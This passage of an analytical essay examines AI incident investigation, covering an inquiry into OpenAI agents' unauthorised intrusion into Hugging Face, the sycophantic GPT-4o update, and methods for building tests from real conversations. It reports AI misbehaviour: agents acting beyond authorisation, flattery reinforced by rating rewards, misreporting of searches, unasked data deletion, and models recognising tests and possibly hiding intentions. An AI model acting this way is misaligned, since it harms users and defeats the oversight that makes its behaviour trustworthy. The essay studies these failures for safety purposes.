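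METR's agreed scope excluded much of what the NTSB would have examined. At Tempe, the NTSB looked beyond the software to Uber's supervision of its operators. At OpenAI, the equivalent question is why staff did not act sooner. OpenAI says in its technical report that an internal team saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. It says a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. METR's terms excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The public has only OpenAI's account of those subjects, although the company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

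OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so METR's report paraphrases the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers can't check this, whereas an NTSB docket lets an outside engineer look for something the investigators missed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR describes the instructions, but a tester would need their exact wording to repeat the run.

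Hugging Face had published its own technical account in July, which provided one outside check on the facts. METR's analysis matched that account on when the agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems. When a failure stays inside one company, there is no second set of records like this.

The NTSB publicises recommendations that nobody has carried out. It made 50 recommendations after a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that when leaders of a House committee said their bill addressed these recommendations, the Board wrote to two committees to disagree and published a side-by-side comparison. Publicity does not guarantee action. The NTSB had been recommending one of the disputed technologies since 2008, and *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson,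 2026) reports that its chair was still pressing Congress in July 2026.

OpenAI's fixes went to an internal safety group and a board committee for review. Some of its promises are specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, when staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor with the alert log could count how often staff did this, but OpenAI has not said it will publish those figures.

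The METR inquiry had the advantage of speed. Its report appeared six weeks after the intrusion ended, while the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. A final report published 20 months after an AI incident might describe a model that its developer had already replaced several times.

### Proposals for a standing investigator

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, an NTSB for software, in 2017, before today's language models existed. In November 2026, DiMolfetta reported on a bill in the US Congress to create a board covering both cybersecurity and AI (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

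The US Cyber Safety Review Board is a discouraging precedent. The government set it up in 2022 with part-time members from government and industry. It published useful reports, including one on a breach of Microsoft's email service, but it could not compel companies to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were still investigating attacks on telephone networks. A new board would be harder to stop if Congress created it by statute, with its own budget and fixed terms for its members.

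To improve on the METR inquiry, such a board would need the power to demand logs, order a company to preserve the exact model and settings, and decide for itself what to publish. It would also need a rule for choosing cases, because even the AI Incident Database, which misses most failures, adds about 50 a month. The board could investigate every incident above a set level of harm, plus a few near misses it might learn from.

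Companies would object that logs contain trade secrets and customers' data. OpenAI removed several details from METR's report to protect its own intellectual property. Confidentiality is a good reason to redact, but it doesn't follow that the company under investigation should decide what to redact. The NTSB also has to protect trade secrets, and it still publishes a docket.

Security is a harder problem. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help somebody repeat the attack, and a board that held copies of powerful models would attract thieves. The board could examine models on the developer's premises, as METR's team did with the transcripts, and withhold technical details until the affected companies had fixed their systems. Some details might have to stay secret permanently, which would make the board's conclusions harder for outsiders to check than those of a crash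 investigation.

Few people have the expertise to do this work, and AI companies pay them well. The METR team had three people and needed a lot of help from OpenAI's researchers. An AI board could borrow companies' engineers, as the NTSB does through its party system, but it would need enough permanent staff to notice when those engineers were steering the inquiry.

The last objection is **legal exposure**, since engineers may write less frankly if their words could appear in a lawsuit. Congress would have to give an AI board's reports the same protection from use in civil suits that the NTSB's reports have, though that protection does not cover factual reports by NTSB investigators. Without it, company lawyers would have good reason to contest every request for documents.

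Developers could improve on the July inquiry without waiting for a board, by agreeing terms with an outside group before anything goes wrong, when neither side knows what the records will show. The agreement should let the group choose its own sample of logs, look at how staff responded and report any request the company refused. It should also name a third party to settle disputes over redactions.

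## Turning an AI incident into a test

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a good case for trying the driving procedure on a language model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI published an unusually full account of it, which Willison (2025), a software developer, compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Unlike a crash, the failure also had no moment of impact, and many users liked the model's responses.

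### What the tests showed before release

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

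The update had gone through four kinds of check.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the best of the candidate versions | Mostly about harm by malicious users |
| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users | Users liked it and came back more often | People can like flattery as much as good advice |
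| Conversations with expert testers | Some said it felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test |

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. In both accounts, people had noticed something and the company released the update anyway because of the A/B results.

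Those results were weaker evidence than they looked because the A/B test judged the model partly by the same kind of rating used to train it. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to get them in a test, even if its behavior has become worse in other ways.

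OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. A regression test that only required each version to be no worse than the last would have used a faulty model as its standard.

### What OpenAI added

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported scores from a sycophancy test that used a fixed set of messages resembling real use. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, which is 64 percent lower (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common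 for paying users. The two sets of results roughly agree, although the first compares scores and the second compares rates, and OpenAI gave no sample sizes.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement for now but argues that targeting the specific misbehaviour won't work in the long term. A model could learn to flatter in ways the score doesn't detect. Measuring live conversations is only a partial check if the same grader scores them. People who haven't seen the grader's criteria could rate a sample of the conversations.

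The sycophancy test did not cover related failures either. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced two sets of difficult conversations, one on emotional reliance and one on signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The August version of ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released before the second set existed, gave acceptable answers on that set 27 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the October version.

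The real improvement is probably smaller than those figures. OpenAI built the sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the old model at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would add new cases chosen without looking at either model's answers.

### The conversion, step by step

As with the Tempe crash, the tester starts by separating the layers of cause, because each needs its own test.

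| Layer | What happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Several changes that each looked beneficial may have combined badly | Score versions with each change alone and with all of them together |
| Model | It endorsed whatever the user seemed to believe | Conversations in which the user is wrong |
| Memory | Stored facts about the user sometimes made sycophancy worse | The same conversation with memory on and off |
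| Review | No launch test measured sycophancy | Put a model known to be sycophantic through the review without telling the reviewers |
| Decision | Approval ratings outweighed the testers' doubts | Check past launches for objections that managers overrode, and what happened next |

OpenAI named user feedback, memory and fresher data among the changes. Trying every combination of these three would take eight versions of the model (2³). That may be too expensive with a full-sized model, but a developer could start with a small one.

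The functional scenario might read: "A user describes a plan or belief that is mistaken or risky, shows how they feel about it, and asks what the assistant thinks." The cereal cafe is one concrete case. The logical scenario adds ranges, with suggested values below.

| What varies | Values to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Business, health, relationships, politics, the user's own writing | OpenAI described several kinds of harm besides flattery |
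| User's stated belief | Strongly for, neutral, strongly against | Shows whether the answer follows the user |
| How wrong the user is | Correct, doubtful, clearly wrong, dangerous | A good answer to a correct user is to agree |
| Length of conversation | 1, 10 and 100 messages | OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| Memory | Off, neutral facts, facts that show past enthusiasm | Memory may make sycophancy worse |
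| Route to the model | Chat product, direct programming access | The surrounding software can change the answer |

The last row is easy to overlook. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs, found large differences between responses in the chat interface and responses through direct access to the model. A tester who uses direct access for convenience may be testing behavior that ordinary users never encounter.

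The pass criterion is harder to write for a flattering answer than for a car, because flattery is harder to detect than a collision. One solution is to compare answers that should match. The tester presents the same business plan three times, as a stranger's, as one the user loves and as one the user doubts, and asks for a rating out of 10 each time. If the ratings are 3, 7 and 2, the user's opinion of the plan is influencing the model's rating.

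A model that gave every plan an 8 would pass a test of consistency alone, so the neutral rating also has to fall within the range given by people who know the subject and have no reason to please anyone. Their ratings serve the same purpose as the reference driver in the vehicle tests. Like the school-bus tests, the set also needs cases that call for the opposite response, which here means conversations in which the user is right. Somebody also has to read the written answers, because a model can give a low score and surround it with praise.

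Each case needs repeated runs, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. If the model flatters in 10 percent of runs, 30 runs give a tester about a 96 percent chance of seeing the flattery at least once.

Finally, the tester runs the set on the April 2025 version to confirm that it fails, then on the replacement. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, so only a developer that keeps copies of withdrawn versions can test the April version. The tester should rerun the set after every change to the training, the memory feature or the standing instructions, even one that seems small, because OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle.

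### Tests built from real conversations

A test set written from one incident covers only problems that somebody has already noticed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for unnoticed ones. It uses language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and then to assess whether the assistant caused the change. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models.

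In one incident, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows. Without asking or making a backup, the assistant wrote code that deleted them. This is easy to turn into a test. A tester can vary the wording and the value of the data, and the assistant passes if it asks first or makes the deletion reversible. But because the search starts with unhappy users, it would tend to miss sycophancy that people enjoy.

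In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method developed at OpenAI that avoids choosing cases. It works like a counterfactual simulation of a crash.

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.
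3. Use another language model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count known kinds, which gives a forecast for each.
4. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For disallowed content, the researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the older tests predicted 7. Three of the older tests' six misses involved extremist content. No model had failed those tests, so they could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall.

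Predicting the size of the rates was harder. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it did better on 8 of the 11 whose rates changed most. The researchers made these forecasts without seeing the results, but revised them after the model's release, so they were not pure predictions.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual |
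|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while claiming to have searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The second row is the closest to the GPT-4o case, and there the forecast was too low by a factor of three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real product, which they regard as fixable. The method also regenerates only one reply and takes the rest of the conversation from the old model. That conversation may no longer fit how the new model behaves, much as recorded sensor data stops matching once new software steers differently. Simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts in early trials, but a failure that builds over weeks would still be hard to detect with this method.

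Software agents are harder to test this way because their actions change files and accounts. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had a second model imitate the results of the agent's commands, using the original session and a copy of the code. A third model, asked which of two sessions was real, picked the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, about chance. A developer can therefore test some destructive actions without giving an unreleased agent access to live systems.

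Outsiders cannot repeat most of this, because OpenAI and its competitors generally cannot share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts based on recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

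Simulated users are another source of variants. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) instructs a program to play a user with mental-health difficulties, has a model score the chatbot's replies, and checks the scoring against clinicians. OpenAI also uses simulated conversations. It says its newer models followed its safety rules in 99 percent of long exchanges about self-harm, up from 86 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. The usefulness of such figures depends on whether the simulated users write like people in distress, which clinicians can judge better than the developer can.

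### What transfers from cars and what does not

Much of the driving procedure transfers with little change. The GPT-4o failure, like the Tempe crash, had several layers of cause, and testers can vary the conversation around it to see how far the weakness extends. After a fix, the developer can check it by measuring the same behaviour in live use. An AI system's logs may be even more useful than a car's, because a saved conversation, with its memory and standing instructions, can reproduce nearly everything the model received.

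The lack of an **operating domain** is a bigger problem. A robotaxi company can list the roads and weather in which its cars work, but people can ask a chatbot about anything. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The best substitute is a random sample of recent use, redrawn often. A company with a narrower product, such as a tax assistant, can still define a domain and test whether the assistant declines requests outside it.

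Chatbots have no agreed equivalent of miles driven either. Williams and colleagues count failures per 100,000 replies. OpenAI has also published rates per user, estimating that 0.07 percent of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That rate doesn't measure failures, since it counts people in difficulty whether or not the chatbot answered them well. A rate per reply, though, can hide how harm is distributed, because 100 bad replies in a million might go to 100 people once each or to one person 100 times. Developers should publish both rates, with separate figures for the heaviest users.

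Physical laws also don't limit the variants of a language test. A boundary search works for cars because danger usually rises steadily as distance shrinks, but rewording a message can change a model's answer with no such pattern. Testers can still lengthen a conversation step by step and look for the point at which answers get worse. For other kinds of variation, the best available approach is to estimate rates from random samples of real use, search deliberately for new failures, and keep the two results separate. Waymo's coverage check would also work here, using incidents that the test writers have not seen.

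A third difference is that a model may **recognise a test** and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of those from ordinary tests, 5.4 percent of those from real conversations and 5.1 percent of those from simulated conversations. Models also sometimes notice tests without being asked. In one group of tests for scheming, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 27 percent of runs. Marius Hobbhahn, who evaluates AI models, said in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that some training meant to improve a model's behaviour had at least doubled this awareness.

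Tests built from real conversations are the best answer so far. Testers should also report how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and rerun both failed and passed tests without obvious cues such as exam-style wording. If the results change, the original score is not evidence of how the model behaves in use. These checks depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may produce reasoning that is harder to read or learn to hide their intentions.

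The last difference is that published tests can end up in the text that developers use to train later models. A model might then score well because it has already seen the questions. WildChat has been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on it, though Williams and colleagues do not measure the effect. Using a test score as a training reward, as OpenAI did with sycophancy, can make the score similarly misleading even if the test never leaks. Driving software that learns from examples can have both problems.

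A developer can publish the functional scenario and the pass criterion while keeping the concrete conversations private, and write new ones for each release. If a model scores 95 percent on the old set and 80 percent on new cases of equal difficulty, it has probably learned the old set. Private tests are harder for outsiders to trust, so an independent body should hold some of them.

### When the first incident is too late

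We can learn from an incident only after it happens, and critics can fairly object that one failure of a powerful AI system might be catastrophic. Testing a sample of conversations does not remove this problem, because the sample can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, according to Tom's Hardware. If each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 90 times in the first week.

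Near misses and lesser failures can supply tests before a serious failure occurs if they share its mechanism, are common and recoverable, and somebody acts on them in time. Praise for a silly business idea and agreement with a delusion plausibly share a mechanism. But OpenAI's leaders received strange emails from users absorbed in their conversations with ChatGPT in March 2025, a month before the update, and the company's tests for delusion and emotional reliance did not come until October. By late November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises while using ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot was the cause, but they show that serious harm can occur while a developer is still learning from milder failures.

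The Hugging Face intrusion is a similar case. OpenAI staff had seen unauthorised activity in late May, and a test written from it in June might have prevented the intrusion.

The reply fails when there is no milder version of the harm to observe. A new ability can make a new kind of harm possible, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may not reveal it. A model that behaved well whenever the stakes were low, or whenever it detected a test, would also produce no useful near misses. For these cases, developers need methods that start from what could go wrong, such as the hazard analysis Waymo uses alongside its scenarios. They also need to limit what a system can access until it has passed its tests, for example by giving an agent a simulated payment system before a real one.

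Testing before release can also reveal lesser failures, if the developer is willing to slow down for them. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports that OpenAI does not think the industry has solved its problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A developer could make its willingness to slow down checkable by recording, for each lesser failure it finds, which more serious failure might follow and what work stops until a test for the more serious failure exists.
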